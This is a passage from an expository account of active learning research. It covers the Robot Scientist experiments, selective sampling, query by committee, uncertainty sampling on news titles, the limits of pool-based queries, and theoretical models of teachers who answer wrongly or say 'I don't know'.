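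*Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) gives an example of the reasoning. A yeast strain without the gene YPR060C does not grow on the basic medium. It still does not grow when chorismate is added, but it does when prephenate is added. Yeast makes prephenate from chorismate, so the missing gene must be needed for that step. To choose an experiment, the program worked out which of its remaining hypotheses predicted growth and which did not. It then picked the experiment that it estimated would lead to a single hypothesis at the lowest total cost.

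Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes a test with eight strains and nine chemicals. Using one or two chemicals at a time gave 360 possible experiments, which would have taken more than 180 days to run. The team allowed the robot five rounds. Hayadan, a science news site, reported that the robot reached 79.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 73.9 per cent for always running the cheapest remaining experiment and 57.4 per cent for choosing at random.

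King, Whelan and colleagues found that the robot's strategy cost a third as much as choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. According to Hayadan's report, these savings were for reaching 70 per cent accuracy. The hundredfold saving is probably due in large part to one chemical that cost over 900 times as much as the cheapest. A fifth of the possible experiments used it, so choosing at random was bound to be expensive. The threefold saving is a better measure of the value of choosing questions well.

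People did well in this project when they chose the questions. Nine graduate computer scientists and biologists tried the task, and the best needed about as many rounds as the robot to reach a given accuracy.

Yeast is an imperfect oracle because growth measurements can be wrong, and the Aberystwyth team also ran simulations with 25 per cent noise. But a wrong measurement is an error about something that did happen, so repeating the experiment can correct it. The more basic limit was on which experiments the robot could run. For five of the eight strains, the chemicals needed to tell the candidate enzymes apart were not available, so even the best possible result was a set of two to four candidates.

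The team then extended the approach from one pathway to all known yeast metabolism. In *The Robot Scientist Project*, King (2005) described a model of this metabolism, which still contained reactions whose genes nobody had identified. A later robot, Adam, proposed genes for some of these reactions and tested them. Craven reports that Adam investigated 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, using more than 6.6 million growth measurements, and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. In *The automation of science*, King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) checked Adam's conclusions with experiments done by hand.

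Discover reported that King later built a second robot, Eve, to search for malaria drugs. Similar systems followed in other fields. AI Engineer's *autoresearch and automated experimentation* describes a mobile robot chemist, built in Liverpool in 2020, that chose each new batch of experiments based on earlier results.

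## Asking only about real examples

A learner that chooses its questions from existing examples never shows people a blend that nobody wrote. It can no longer ask about any possible point, so it needs a way to decide which real examples are worth labeling. Researchers published three influential methods for doing this between 1990 and 1994.

### Where the remaining rules disagree

*Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) starts from the *version space*, the set of all rules that fit every label so far. The *region of uncertainty* contains every point that at least two of these rules label differently. Asking about a point outside this region adds nothing, because all the rules already give it the same label.

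*Selective sampling* is a form of stream-based sampling. The learner draws an unlabelled example from the real data and checks whether it lies in the region of uncertainty. If it does, the learner asks for the label and recalculates the region. If not, it discards the example and draws another.

Suppose the spam filter's only feature is the share of capital letters. The highest share it has seen in a legitimate message is 0.31, and the lowest in a spam message is 0.42. The region of uncertainty lies between these two values, so the filter sends a message with a share of 0.35 to the oracle, but not one with a share of 0.6.

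The probability α that a random real example falls in the region measures how much the learner still has to find out. It is also an upper limit on the error of any rule in the version space, since such a rule can only be wrong inside the region. If shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, α is 0.11 here. In *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*, an earlier conference paper on the method, Atlas, Cohn and colleagues estimate that one label from inside the region has the effect of at least 1/α random labels, or about nine here.

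The region is easy to calculate for a threshold but not for a neural network, where countless settings of the weights may fit the same labels. Cohn and colleagues approximated it with two networks that both learn the labelled examples. One also learns to classify as much of the remaining space as possible as negative, and the other as positive. To train them this way, the researchers added random unlabelled points to the training data, marked them all negative for the first network and positive for the second, and gave them less weight than the real labels. The learner then requests labels only for examples on which the two networks differ.

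They tested this on a threshold function with 25 inputs. They estimated from curves fitted to the results that 150 labels left an error of about 4 per cent with selective sampling and 13 per cent with random examples. The gain was much smaller on a practical problem, predicting whether a small electrical power system was at risk of overload. With 2,500 labels, a single round of selective sampling reduced the error from 4.82 to 4.21 per cent. The labels in that test came from solving a system of equations, so the oracle was again a calculation.

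Cohn and colleagues expected selective sampling to lose its advantage on complicated categories. When a network has many hidden units or the examples have many features, the rules that fit the labels may disagree almost everywhere until learning is nearly finished. The region of uncertainty then covers almost everything, so selective sampling is little better than choosing examples to label at random.

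### A committee of two

All but one of the rules may agree on an input at the very edge of the region of uncertainty, so its label would eliminate almost nothing. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed a test that favours more even splits. The learner picks an even number of rules at random from the version space and asks about an input that half of them classify as positive and half as negative.

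The version with two members is the simplest, and Freund, Seung and colleagues, in *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, set it out in three steps:

1. Draw an unlabelled example at random from the real data.
2. Pick two rules at random from those that fit all the labels so far.
3. If the two rules give the example different labels, ask the oracle. Otherwise discard it.

If a fraction χ of the version space classifies an example as positive, the two rules disagree with probability 2χ(1 − χ). This is a half when the version space is evenly split, and about 2 per cent when it is split 99 to 1. The committee is therefore about 25 times as likely to ask about an evenly split example as about one split 99 to 1.

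The error falls exponentially with the number of questions if each answer supplies at least some fixed amount of information on average. A yes-or-no answer can supply at most one bit, and for a threshold the average is about 0.84 bits. Freund and colleagues proved that for a broad family of rules with flat boundaries, the average never drops below about 0.67 bits, however many features there are.

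The information from *n* answers grows in proportion to *n*, but it can't exceed the information in the labels of all the examples the learner has drawn, which grows only with the logarithm of their number. The number of examples drawn between questions must therefore grow exponentially. A long gap between questions means that two randomly chosen rules from the version space rarely disagree. This argument assumes that the true rule is itself a random draw from a known distribution, so a randomly chosen rule disagrees with the truth just as rarely.

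The learner can also use the lengthening gaps to decide when to stop. In *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997), the learner stops once it has discarded more than (1/ε) ln(π²(*n* + 1)²/3δ) examples in a row, where *n* is the number of questions asked so far. For an error (ε) of 1 per cent, a chance of failure (δ) of 5 per cent and ten questions asked, that is about 900 messages without a disagreement.

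Finding a question therefore becomes slow. Seung and colleagues noted that the search time grows as the inverse of the error, so at an error of one in a thousand the learner discards roughly a thousand messages for each one it asks about. They thought methods that construct their questions might be faster. Their own tests used a program as the teacher, so no person had to recognise the examples.

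### Why the learner needs to see real data

These researchers' strongest argument for using real examples came from theory. Eisenberg and Rivest's *On the Sample Complexity of PAC-Learning Using Random and Chosen Examples* (1990) considers a learner that can both draw random labelled examples and make membership queries about any point. The paper proves that for many common categories, including thresholds, rectangles and halfspaces, the learner still needs on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/δ) examples in total, which is no better than with random examples alone.

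This is consistent with bisection having found a spam threshold to within 0.001 in ten questions, because a narrow interval guarantees a small error only if few real messages fall inside it. Suppose the learner knows that the threshold lies between 0.370 and 0.371, and that 1 per cent of all mail is a newsletter whose share of capitals is always 0.3705. The learner has never asked about that value, so its rule may get every copy of the newsletter wrong, which makes the error 1 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent.

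*On the Sample Complexity of Pac-learning using Random and Chosen Examples* (Eisenberg, 1992), a thesis partly based on the joint work, proves this. In the proof, an adversary finds a second rule that differs from the true one only where the learner is very unlikely to look. It then moves a fraction ε of the probability onto a single point where the two rules differ. Unless the learner draws that point, it can't tell which rule is correct, so any answer is wrong in one of the two cases. The chance of missing the point in *m* random draws is (1 − ε)ᵐ. For the newsletter, it takes about 300 draws to bring that chance down to 5 per cent.

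Membership queries do help if the learner knows in advance that the data contain no such spikes. Eisenberg shows that if no interval of width *a* holds more than a fraction *sa* of the mail, log₂(*s*/ε) queries are enough to learn a threshold with error ε. An error of 0.001 takes ten queries when the mail is spread evenly (*s* = 1) and 17 when *s* is 100.

Freund and colleagues found a related weakness in constructed questions. Suppose half of all mail is in English and half in French, and each language has its own threshold. A learner that asks ten questions about English messages, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, gains one bit of information per question and narrows the possible pairs of thresholds by a factor of 1,024. But if it predicts with a rule picked at random from those that remain, its expected error has only halved, from a third to a sixth, because it has asked nothing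 about French messages. A committee that watches real mail would soon disagree about a French message and ask about it.

### 319,463 news titles

The third method suits a learner that has a whole archive available. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, introduced uncertainty sampling for a fixed pool of texts. It needs only one classifier, which must be able to estimate the probability that a text belongs to the category. In each round, the classifier scores every unlabelled text, and the learner asks about the few with probabilities closest to 0.5. The learner then trains a new classifier on all the labels so far.

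Their classifier compared how often each word occurred in texts inside and outside the category. For each word *w* in a title, it took the logarithm of P(*w* | in category)/P(*w* | not in category), then added these up to get a score *s*. The estimated probability was 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* + *bs*))), with *a* and *b* fitted to the labelled titles. The constant *b* can reduce extreme scores, which arise because the sum treats words as independent when they often occur together.

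The data were the titles of 371,454 items that the Associated Press news agency sent out between 1988 and early 1993. Lewis and Gale set aside 51,991 at random for testing, which left 319,463 for training. They defined ten rare categories. The largest, "hostages", covered about one training title in 200, and the smallest, "tickertalk", about one in 1,500. At such rates, labelling titles at random wastes nearly all the effort. If one title in 1,000 belongs to a category, a random sample of 500 has about a 60 per cent chance of containing no positive examples.

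Each run began with three positive titles picked at random. The learner then went through 249 rounds of four labels, for 999 labelled titles in total. In each round it took the two titles scored just above 0.5 and the two just below, partly to avoid using all four labels on copies of the same title. Lewis and Gale ran this ten times for each category, with different starting titles.

They compared it with two alternatives. In *relevance sampling*, the titles to be labeled are the ones the classifier rates most likely to belong to the category. *Random sampling* began with the same kind of three-title start and added randomly chosen titles, in sets of various sizes up to the full training data. They scored each classifier by combining precision (P), the share of the titles it selected that belonged to the category, with recall (R), the share of the category's titles that it found. The combined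 score is 2PR/(P + R), and a perfect classifier gets 1.

| Category | Positive titles in training data | Uncertainty sampling, 999 labels | Relevance sampling, 999 labels | All 319,463 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tickertalk | 208 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| boxoffice | 314 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| bonds | 470 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| nielsens | 511 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| burma | 510 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
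| dukakis | 642 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| ireland | 780 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| quayle | 786 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| budget | 1,176 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| hostages | 1,560 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Uncertainty sampling beat relevance sampling in every category, though no method worked for "tickertalk". In most categories, fewer than 1,000 labels on chosen examples did as well as 100,000 or more on random ones. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 500-fold, comes from some cases where random sampling needed 500 times as many labels to reach the same score.

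That figure probably overstates the method's advantage. In six of the ten categories, 999 labels gave a better classifier than all 319,463, which suggests that the classifier used large training sets poorly. Lewis and Gale suspected that it kept far too many words as features. A classifier that handled large samples better would have narrowed the gap. The figure also leaves out the work of finding the three positive titles that the method was given. For a category that covers one title in 1,000, finding them by labelling random titles would take about 3,000 labels. Lewis and Gale suggested that in practice a person could start the process by supplying a few relevant words.

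In the experiment, the program looked up each answer in a database instead of asking a person. A story belonged to a category if the keyword the agency had attached to it contained a certain string of letters. The "bonds" category therefore included an obituary of the ornithologist James Bond and a story about the civil rights leader Julian Bond. It left out "Treasury Shifts Borrowing Away From Long-Term Bonds", because the keyword for that story was "TreasuryBorrowing". People reading the titles would have labelled all three differently. Lewis and Gale considered this a useful test of how well the method coped with errors in the labels. But the experiment gives no evidence on whether people can label the titles a classifier is least sure about.

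### Whether the 1992 failure caused the change

Writers usually present asking only about real examples as the response to Lang and Baum's unreadable characters. Settles describes their experiment, says the same approach might produce gibberish in text or speech, and writes that stream-based and pool-based sampling "have been proposed to address these limitations."

Selective sampling was published about three years before the experiment with handwritten characters, so that experiment cannot be its origin. The paper by Atlas and colleagues, in the proceedings of a 1989 conference, already defines the region of uncertainty, describes how to filter real examples and reports a test of the result. It justifies filtering for cases where drawing an example is easy compared with labelling it.

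"Query by Committee" was published in the same year as the failed experiment. Seung and colleagues wanted a general principle for choosing questions, and mention Baum's work only as an example of an existing query algorithm. In their first paper, from the same year, Freund and colleagues justify filtering with Eisenberg and Rivest's theorem and don't mention human labellers. Even in 1994, Cohn and colleagues cite Baum and Lang only for the algorithm. They worry about constructed questions because a learner that doesn't know the real distribution may assume a very different one.

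Lewis and Gale objected to constructed questions because an artificial text "probably would be uninterpretable by a human teacher." Lang and Baum had found much the same problem with images, but Lewis and Gale don't cite them and present the point as a fact about language. In the preceding sentence, they say that creating artificial examples is no problem in many learning tasks, which suggests they didn't take Lang and Baum's 1992 result as a general warning.

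Freund and colleagues do make the connection in their 1997 paper. They describe Baum and Lang's trouble with character images and say that their own algorithm "may avoid the problem" because it asks about random real inputs. The paper's analysis extends the one from 1992, so the failure had become an additional argument for a method already justified in another way.

Citations don't record what researchers heard from colleagues or at conferences, and the 1992 result may well have discouraged work on query synthesis. It may also have helped make pool-based sampling the standard choice. But these papers give a simpler explanation for most of the change. Unlabelled text and speech had become plentiful, labels were still expensive, and according to the theory, a learner needed to see real data anyway.

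### What a pool cannot do

Restricting the learner to real examples can greatly increase the number of labels it needs in the worst case. In Dasgupta's example, the data lie on a circle and a halfspace contains only a small arc of them. A learner that chooses from a pool then needs on the order of 1/ε labels, compared with ln(1/ε) for one that synthesizes its queries. Wang and Dughmi credit earlier researchers with discovering this gap and trace it to the problem of finding a tiny interval on a line.

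If exactly one of *n* points in a row is positive, the learner has to ask about nearly all of them in the worst case. The same is true if the points lie on a convex curve, such as an arc of a circle, and the learner may ask only about these points. A straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so any of them could be the positive one.

Questions on a much larger circle solve that case. For data of any shape, Wang and Dughmi find a central point such that every halfspace containing it also contains at least a third of the data. They then draw a square around the data, centred on this point, and ask about its four corners. If three corners have the same label, so does everything in the triangle between them, which holds at least a third of the points. Otherwise, the learner asks about the centre and the midpoints of two sides. Seven questions or fewer settle the labels of at least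 a twelfth of the remaining points. A million points therefore need at most about 1,100 questions, while the pool-based learner might need nearly a million.

Synthesized queries still don't help a learner find a tiny interval on a line. A halfspace that contains only one of the data points extends far beyond the data, so the learner can find it by asking about points well away from the data, but a tiny interval doesn't extend that far.

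These results are compatible with Eisenberg and Rivest's theorem because Wang and Dughmi count only labels, not the unlabelled examples the learner draws. Eisenberg and Rivest counted every example, and each random example in their model came with its label. Wang and Dughmi's learner first draws on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/ε) real points, which would reveal the newsletter at 0.3705, and then uses synthesized queries to work out their labels. It sees as much data as the theorem requires but needs labels for very little of it. For some categories, the committee of Freund and colleagues achieves the same reduction without constructing queries, using about 1/ε unlabelled examples and log(1/ε) labels.

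In practice, a pool usually requires fewer questions than this, because the hard case arises only when one label is very rare. If the oracle is a person, they could give arbitrary answers to questions at the corners of the square, which may lie far outside the real data.

### Real examples that are still hard to label

According to Settles, questions drawn from the real distribution are guaranteed to be sensible. A person can at least recognise what kind of thing they are looking at, which was often not true of the blends. But a sensible question may still have no clear answer, since people sometimes write digits that could be a 1 or a 7. All three methods tend to select such examples, because rules that give clear digits the same label often give sloppy ones different labels.

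Wrong answers can also do as much damage as they did with bisection. Cohn and colleagues and Freund and colleagues all assume that every answer is correct, and Freund and colleagues call this the main restriction on their results. In both methods, a wrong answer permanently removes the true rule from the version space. Suppose the spam threshold is 0.37 and the first message has a share of 0.38. If the person wrongly calls it legitimate, the learner never asks about anything below 0.38 again, and it misclassifies about 1 per cent of evenly spread mail. If the person makes the same mistake on a message with a share of 0.9, the learner never asks about anything below 0.9 and gets more than half of all mail wrong. Mistakes on ambiguous examples are more likely but usually do less damage, because those examples tend to lie near the true boundary.

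Wrong answers do less harm in uncertainty sampling, because it trains a new classifier on all the labels and later answers can outweigh a bad one. It worked despite the mislabelled "bonds" titles, but the database's labels for the test data contained the same mistakes, so the scores don't show how well the classifier would have matched a person's idea of the category.

A pool may also contain very few examples near the boundary. If no message in the archive has a share of capitals between 0.35 and 0.40, the learner can't tell where in that range the threshold lies. This does no harm while new mail resembles the archive, because almost no messages will fall in the gap, but it starts to matter if senders change their habits.

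A more serious problem occurs when the learner never discovers part of the category. Cohn and colleagues showed this with a category made of two separate triangles, using a simpler method in which a single network asked only about points where its output was between 0.1 and 0.9. The first random sample contained no positive points from the right-hand triangle. The network confidently classified everything on that side as negative, so all its later questions were about the left-hand triangle, and after ten rounds it had still not found the other one. Lewis and Gale also used a single classifier and saw a milder form of the problem. When the three starting titles were badly unrepresentative of their category, the learner took a long time to find more positive examples.

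## Allowing the answer "I don't know"

A learner that asks only about real examples cannot use the shortcuts that constructed questions allow, such as testing a halfspace with points far outside the data. In the 1990s several theorists kept the constructed questions but dropped the assumption that the oracle can answer them all. Angluin and colleagues did this because of the blurred images between a 5 and a 7 in Lang and Baum's experiment, but the oldest of these models dates from 1991, before Lang and Baum published.

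| Model | Bad answers | Where they occur | Limit | Categories proved learnable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random omissions | "I don't know" | A coin toss decides for each input | Any fraction below 1 | Hidden lists of features |
| Limited membership queries | "I don't know" | Wherever an adversary puts them | A given number of inputs | Hidden lists, decision trees, finite automata |
| Malicious membership queries | Wrong labels | Wherever an adversary puts them | A given number of inputs | Hidden lists, decision trees, finite automata |
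| Consistently ignorant teacher | "I don't know" | Only where the teacher's other answers do not imply a label | No fixed number | Hidden lists, boxes |
| Unreliable boundary queries | Wrong labels or none | Near the true boundary | A given distance from the boundary | Two halfspaces, some kinds of hidden list |

The adversary represents the worst case, so a guarantee that holds against an adversary holds no matter which questions get bad answers. In all of these models, answers are *persistent*, meaning that the same question always gets the same answer. The learner therefore gains nothing by repeating a question, such as asking a teacher again to label an image that the teacher could not label the first time.

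### Random gaps

In *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, Angluin and Slonim toss a biased coin once for every possible input. With probability *p* the teacher can never label that input, and otherwise always labels it correctly. The category to be learned is defined by hidden lists of features. For example, a message is spam if it has every feature on at least one list.

With a perfect teacher, the learner removes features from a spam message one at a time and stops when removing any remaining feature would make the message legitimate. If the teacher sometimes says "I don't know", the learner can stop too early, because every removal it tries may get either that answer or "not spam". Angluin and Slonim's learner therefore also tries removing two features at once, then three, up to some depth *d*. Suppose *d* is 3 and the message still has four features it doesn't need. There are 14 ways to remove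 one, two or three of the four, and all of them leave a spam message. The learner gets stuck there only if the teacher says "I don't know" to all 14, which has a 1 in 16,384 chance of happening when *p* is one half.

After stopping, the learner treats every message within *d* removals as a possible list and adds it to its rule. Many of these lists are wrong, and counterexamples from equivalence queries expose them later. For *m* lists and *n* features, the expected number of queries is on the order of *mn*² when *p* is at most one half. With five lists and 20 features, *mn*² is 2,000, compared with 100 membership queries with a perfect teacher.

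The method still works for any *p* below 1. The learner in Bshouty and Eiron's *Learning Monotone DNF from a Teacher that Almost Does Not Answer* (2002) stays efficient even if the share of questions that get an answer shrinks as the problem grows, provided it shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial in the numbers of lists and features. Even these rare answers help, because learning from equivalence queries alone would take exponential time. Goldman and Mathais, in *Learning k-term DNF Formulas with an Incomplete Oracle*, extended the random model to lists that can also require a feature to be absent.

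All of this needs someone to answer the equivalence queries correctly. Angluin and Slonim defend this assumption by imagining a learner that predicts the label of each new example and then sees the correct label, so every wrong prediction is a counterexample. A spam filter gets counterexamples in a similar way when users correct its mistakes.

The assumption of random gaps is harder to defend. The method works because the gaps are scattered, so an unanswered question usually has close neighbours that the teacher can answer. But the close neighbours of an unreadable blur are also unreadable. Angluin and Slonim acknowledged that it might be more reasonable to assume the teacher is less certain near the border of the category, and gave handwriting as an example. They chose random gaps because the mathematics was much easier.

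### Gaps in the worst places

Angluin and colleagues defined a *limited membership query* as one whose answer is either correct or "I don't know", with an adversary picking the inputs that get the second answer. The learner can take longer if there are more of these inputs. In the simplest case, a single hidden list, it needs at most *nℓ* + *n* + 1 queries, where *ℓ* is the number of "I don't know" answers it receives. Each such answer adds at most about *n* queries, because the learner has to search the messages just below and just above the one the teacher could not label.

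An adversary can force the learner to ask many more questions by withholding a few well-chosen labels. Suppose there are 20 features and the hidden list contains 18 of them. The adversary refuses to label the message with all 20 features and the 20 messages that lack exactly one. Only one of the 190 messages that lack two features is spam, and the learner may have to ask about 189 of them to find it. If the list contains 17 features and the adversary also refuses to label those 190 messages, the number rises to 1,139. The adversary has then withheld only 211 of about a million labels, whereas the random coin can withhold half a million and the learner still needs only on the order of a few hundred questions.

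In a *malicious membership query*, the adversary can give wrong labels instead of staying silent. This is at least as hard for the learner, since a method that tolerates wrong labels can also handle missing ones by filling them in arbitrarily. Angluin and colleagues left open whether the reverse is true. Their general method treats the wrong answers as a short list of exceptions to the true rule. If the rules in a class can absorb such a list without growing much, and the class can be learned from correct answers, then a learner with equivalence queries can also learn it when some answers are wrong. Decision trees have this property, and so do finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string and accept or reject it.

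Angluin and colleagues proposed a different standard of success for omissions. The final rule has to be right about every input except those that got "I don't know". Those inputs may have no correct label, so the rule can give them any label. The researchers reasoned that if a person could not say whether a blur was a 5 or a 7, the learner's label for it does not matter.

However, the limit on the number of "I don't know" answers is a poor fit for blurry images. Even if every pixel of a 16-by-16 image is either black or white, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible images, and hardly any of them look like a digit. A learner whose running time grows with the number of inputs people can't label has no useful guarantee here, unless it encounters very few of them.

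### Gaps with a describable shape

In *Learning from a Consistently Ignorant Teacher*, Frazier, Goldman and colleagues (1994) let the teacher say "I don't know" any number of times, but not when the label follows from the teacher's other answers. For example, a teacher who says that any message with a prize and a request for bank details is spam cannot say "I don't know" about a message that has both of those and an attachment.

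Such a teacher behaves like a panel of experts that answers only when all its members agree. Suppose two experts label images along the line from a 5 to a 7, and each switches from "5" to "7" at a sharp threshold, one at 0.35 and the other at 0.65. The panel says "5" below 0.35, "7" above 0.65 and "I don't know" in between. These two thresholds are enough to describe the gap, even though it contains infinitely many images.

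The learner here has to reproduce the gaps as well as the labels, so its final rule also outputs "I don't know" between 0.35 and 0.65. This is more useful than an arbitrary label if a later user wants to know when not to trust the classifier. Frazier and colleagues show that such learning is possible for hidden lists and for boxes, which are categories that set a lower and an upper limit on each feature. But for rules built from if-then statements called Horn clauses, gaps in the teacher's knowledge make the problem as hard as learning any number of hidden lists in which features may also have to be absent, and nobody knew an efficient method for that.

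### Reflecting instead of bisecting

In *Learning with unreliable boundary queries*, Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1995) assumed that the oracle may give wrong answers only to questions close to a category's boundary, and that real examples never come from that region. Their main result covers categories made up of the points where two halfspaces overlap. It extends an earlier method of Baum's that required both boundaries to pass through the origin.

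As in Baum's network algorithm, the label of a negative example doesn't show which halfspace it lies outside. Bisection avoids this problem by closing in on the boundary, but this oracle is unreliable there. Blum and colleagues instead take a negative example *q* and a positive example *p*, and ask about 2*p* − *q*, the point on the opposite side of *p* from *q* and at the same distance.

Suppose the positive examples are the points with both coordinates above zero, and *p* is (1, 1). If *q* is (−2, −1), the reflection is (4, 3). The oracle labels it positive, and the learner marks *q*. If *q* is (−2, 3), the reflection is (4, −1), which is a negative example, so the learner leaves *q* unmarked.

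When both of *q*'s coordinates are negative, going from *q* to *p* raises both, and going the same distance again raises them further, so the reflection must be positive. If the reflection is negative, then *q* violates only one of the two conditions. Every unmarked negative example therefore has one positive and one negative coordinate. The product *xy* is below zero for all of these and above zero for all positive examples, so the learner can tell the two groups apart without working out which condition each negative example violates, the step that made the original problem so hard.

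For two halfspaces in general, the product is (⟨w₁, x⟩ − t₁)(⟨w₂, x⟩ − t₂). It expands to a weighted sum of the coordinates, their squares and their pairwise products. If the learner treats all of these as features, it can use linear programming to find a single halfspace. With 200 inputs there are 20,300 features, which is a lot but manageable.

The marked examples would ruin this step, because one such as (−2, −1) has a product of 2, which a positive example might also have. The learner sets them aside and fits a second, ordinary halfspace that separates them from the positive examples. It then labels a new point positive only if the point passes both tests.

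Reflecting through a single positive example is not always enough for the second test. With *p* at (1, 1), the learner also marks (1.9, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1.9). If (0.5, 0.5) is another positive example, no straight line can separate the two positive examples from these two marked points, because the midpoint of the marked points, (0.9, 0.9), lies between the positive examples. Reflecting the marked points through (0.5, 0.5) as well gives (−0.9, 1.1) and (1.1, −0.9), which are both negative. A learner that marks *q* only when the reflections of *q* through all the positive examples are positive can always find a separating line.

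Some reflections will land near the boundary by accident, but in this example the bad answers they get are harmless. Suppose the oracle is unreliable within 0.5 of the boundary and no real example lies that close. Then both coordinates of *p* are above 0.5. If *q* violates both conditions, both coordinates of the reflection are above 1, so the oracle answers correctly. A bad answer can affect only a *q* that violates only one condition, and the two tests work whether or not the learner marks that *q*.

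With this method, unlike bisection, no question depends on an earlier answer, so somebody could prepare them all in advance. There would be many, though, since 100 positive and 100 negative examples give 10,000 reflections.

With images, the questions would also be very odd. Suppose *p* is a 7 and *q* is a 5, with 1 for ink and 0 for blank paper. Each has 50 inked pixels, 20 of which they share. The reflection has the value 2 at the 30 pixels that only the 7 covers and −1 at the 30 that only the 5 covers, and neither is a possible brightness. Cutting the values off at 0 and 1 turns the image back into the original 7, so the learner would be asking about an example whose label it already had. In the model, an oracle is unreliable only near the boundary, but a person is unreliable wherever the question stops looking like a digit, which can be a long way from any boundary. The theorem also covers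 at most two halfspaces, which are probably too few for handwriting.

### Real examples near the boundary

Labelling the doubtful region arbitrarily doesn't increase the error if real examples have zero probability of falling there. If a share *β* of them do fall there, arbitrary labels add at most *β* to the error, so a small *β* matters little if accuracy is the only concern.

It matters more to an algorithm that relies on the assumption while learning. Suppose the oracle is again unreliable within 0.5 of the boundary, and one of the positive examples is (0.1, 0.1). The negative example (−0.2, −3) violates both conditions. Its reflection through (0.1, 0.1) is (0.4, 3.2), which is close enough to the boundary that the oracle may mistakenly call it negative. If it does, the learner leaves the negative example unmarked, although the product of its coordinates is 0.6. The example then looks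 like a positive one with a negative label, and linear programming may find no solution.

Some real inputs fall in doubtful regions. Angluin and Slonim give the sentence "Tom is running back for his school football team" and ask whether "running" is a verb. It is if Tom is on his way back, but not if running back is his position. A fluent speaker cannot label it without more context, even though nobody constructed the sentence to probe a boundary. *Learning from Weak Teachers* (Urner, Ben David and Shamir, 2012) models the same difficulty for cheap labels, such as those from crowdsourcing. Its weak teachers are likely to be right where all the surrounding examples have the same label, but may be less accurate near the boundaries between classes.

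The assumption fails more for some categories than for others. People who write a 5 or a 7 mean to write one or the other, so few real digits are halfway between them. Nothing similar keeps email from falling near the boundary between spam and legitimate mail, and some senders deliberately write messages that do.

Membership queries are also of limited help to a learner that assumes very little. Feldman's *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning* considers a learner that does not assume that any rule in its class fits the labels. If this learner must also handle every possible distribution of examples, membership queries do not let it learn any class that it could not learn without them. They can help when the distribution is known. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* considers learners that must produce a rule when the data have some expected property,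 and must never produce a bad rule when the data lack it. Membership queries cannot make such a learner faster than one that assumes the property and uses only random examples.

### Errors that repetition can remove

Wrong answers are much easier to deal with if the errors are independent. Chen, Hassani and Karbasi (2016), in *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting*, study an oracle that flips the correct label with a probability *ρ* below one half, independently each time. A learner that searches by bisection can therefore ask each question several times and take the majority answer. If *ρ* is 0.1, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten single answers is wrong. Asking each question seven times reduces the chance of any wrong majority to less than 3 per cent, but requires 70 questions instead of ten.

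Chen and colleagues found a more efficient method. For a halfspace through the origin in two dimensions, the unknown is a direction, or equivalently a point on a circle. The learner keeps a probability for every direction and asks the question that splits the total in half. It then multiplies the half that agrees with the answer by 2(1 − *ρ*) and the other half by 2*ρ*, which are 1.8 and 0.2 when *ρ* = 0.1. No answer rules a direction out. A wrong answer cuts the true direction's probability to a fifth, and three correct answers more than restore it, since 1.8³ is about 5.8.

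With *d* features, the learner solves *d* − 1 of these two-dimensional problems and combines the results. It needs on the order of *d*(log(1/*ε*) + log(1/*δ*)) questions in total, where *ε* is the error allowed in the direction and *δ* is the chance of failure. This is within a constant factor of the best possible. In simulations with 1,000 features and the same number of questions for each method, the estimates were about ten times as accurate as those from majority votes when the noise was very low, and about a thousand times as accurate when *ρ* was 0.2. The data and the oracle were synthetic.

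A person looking at a blurred image differs from this oracle in two ways. First, the oracle flips its answers with the same probability everywhere, while a person's answers become more random as the learner approaches the boundary. At *ρ* = ½ both multipliers are 1, so the learner gains nothing from an answer, and taking the majority of repeated answers doesn't help. Second, a person may make the same mistake every time. If someone always reads a certain shape as a 7, asking seven times gives seven identical answers, and a learner that treats them as independent becomes very confident in a wrong answer.

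When errors are persistent, the learner has to compare answers to different but related questions. Jackson, Shamir and Shwartzman do this in *Learning with queries corrupted by classification noise* for lists in which features may also have to be absent, when every combination of features is equally likely. The persistent errors in their paper are still random from one input to the next, so a group of related answers tends to contain enough correct ones. But a person who misreads one blur will probably misread similar ones in the same way.

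### Abstentions as information

In all the models so far, "I don't know" counts only as a missing answer. But if a labeller abstains more often near the boundary, the learner can use the abstentions to find it. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) presents an algorithm that does this.

To find a threshold between 0 and 1, the learner asks repeatedly about three points, which lie a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way along the remaining interval. Suppose the threshold is at 0.3 and the labeller answers at *x* with probability √|*x* − 0.3|. The labeller answers about 22 per cent of the time at 0.25, 45 per cent at 0.5 and 67 per cent at 0.75. Once the learner has asked often enough to be sure that the labeller answers more often at 0.75 than at 0.5, it concludes that the threshold is closer to 0.5 than to 0.75 and drops the top quarter of the interval.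 It then repeats this on what is left. It also compares the labels themselves and acts on whichever difference becomes clear first.

The labels can be almost worthless near the threshold without greatly increasing the number of questions needed. Yan and colleagues use two exponents to describe the labeller. At a distance *Δ* from the threshold, the chance of an answer is on the order of *Δ*^α, and the labels are more accurate than a coin toss by an amount on the order of *Δ*^β. An earlier algorithm needed about ε^(−α−2β) questions for an error of ε and required both exponents as inputs. Yan and colleagues' algorithm needs about ε^(−α) questions and requires neither exponent. If both exponents are one half and ε is 0.01, it needs 10 questions instead of 1,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. They also extend the method from thresholds to smooth boundaries in more dimensions.

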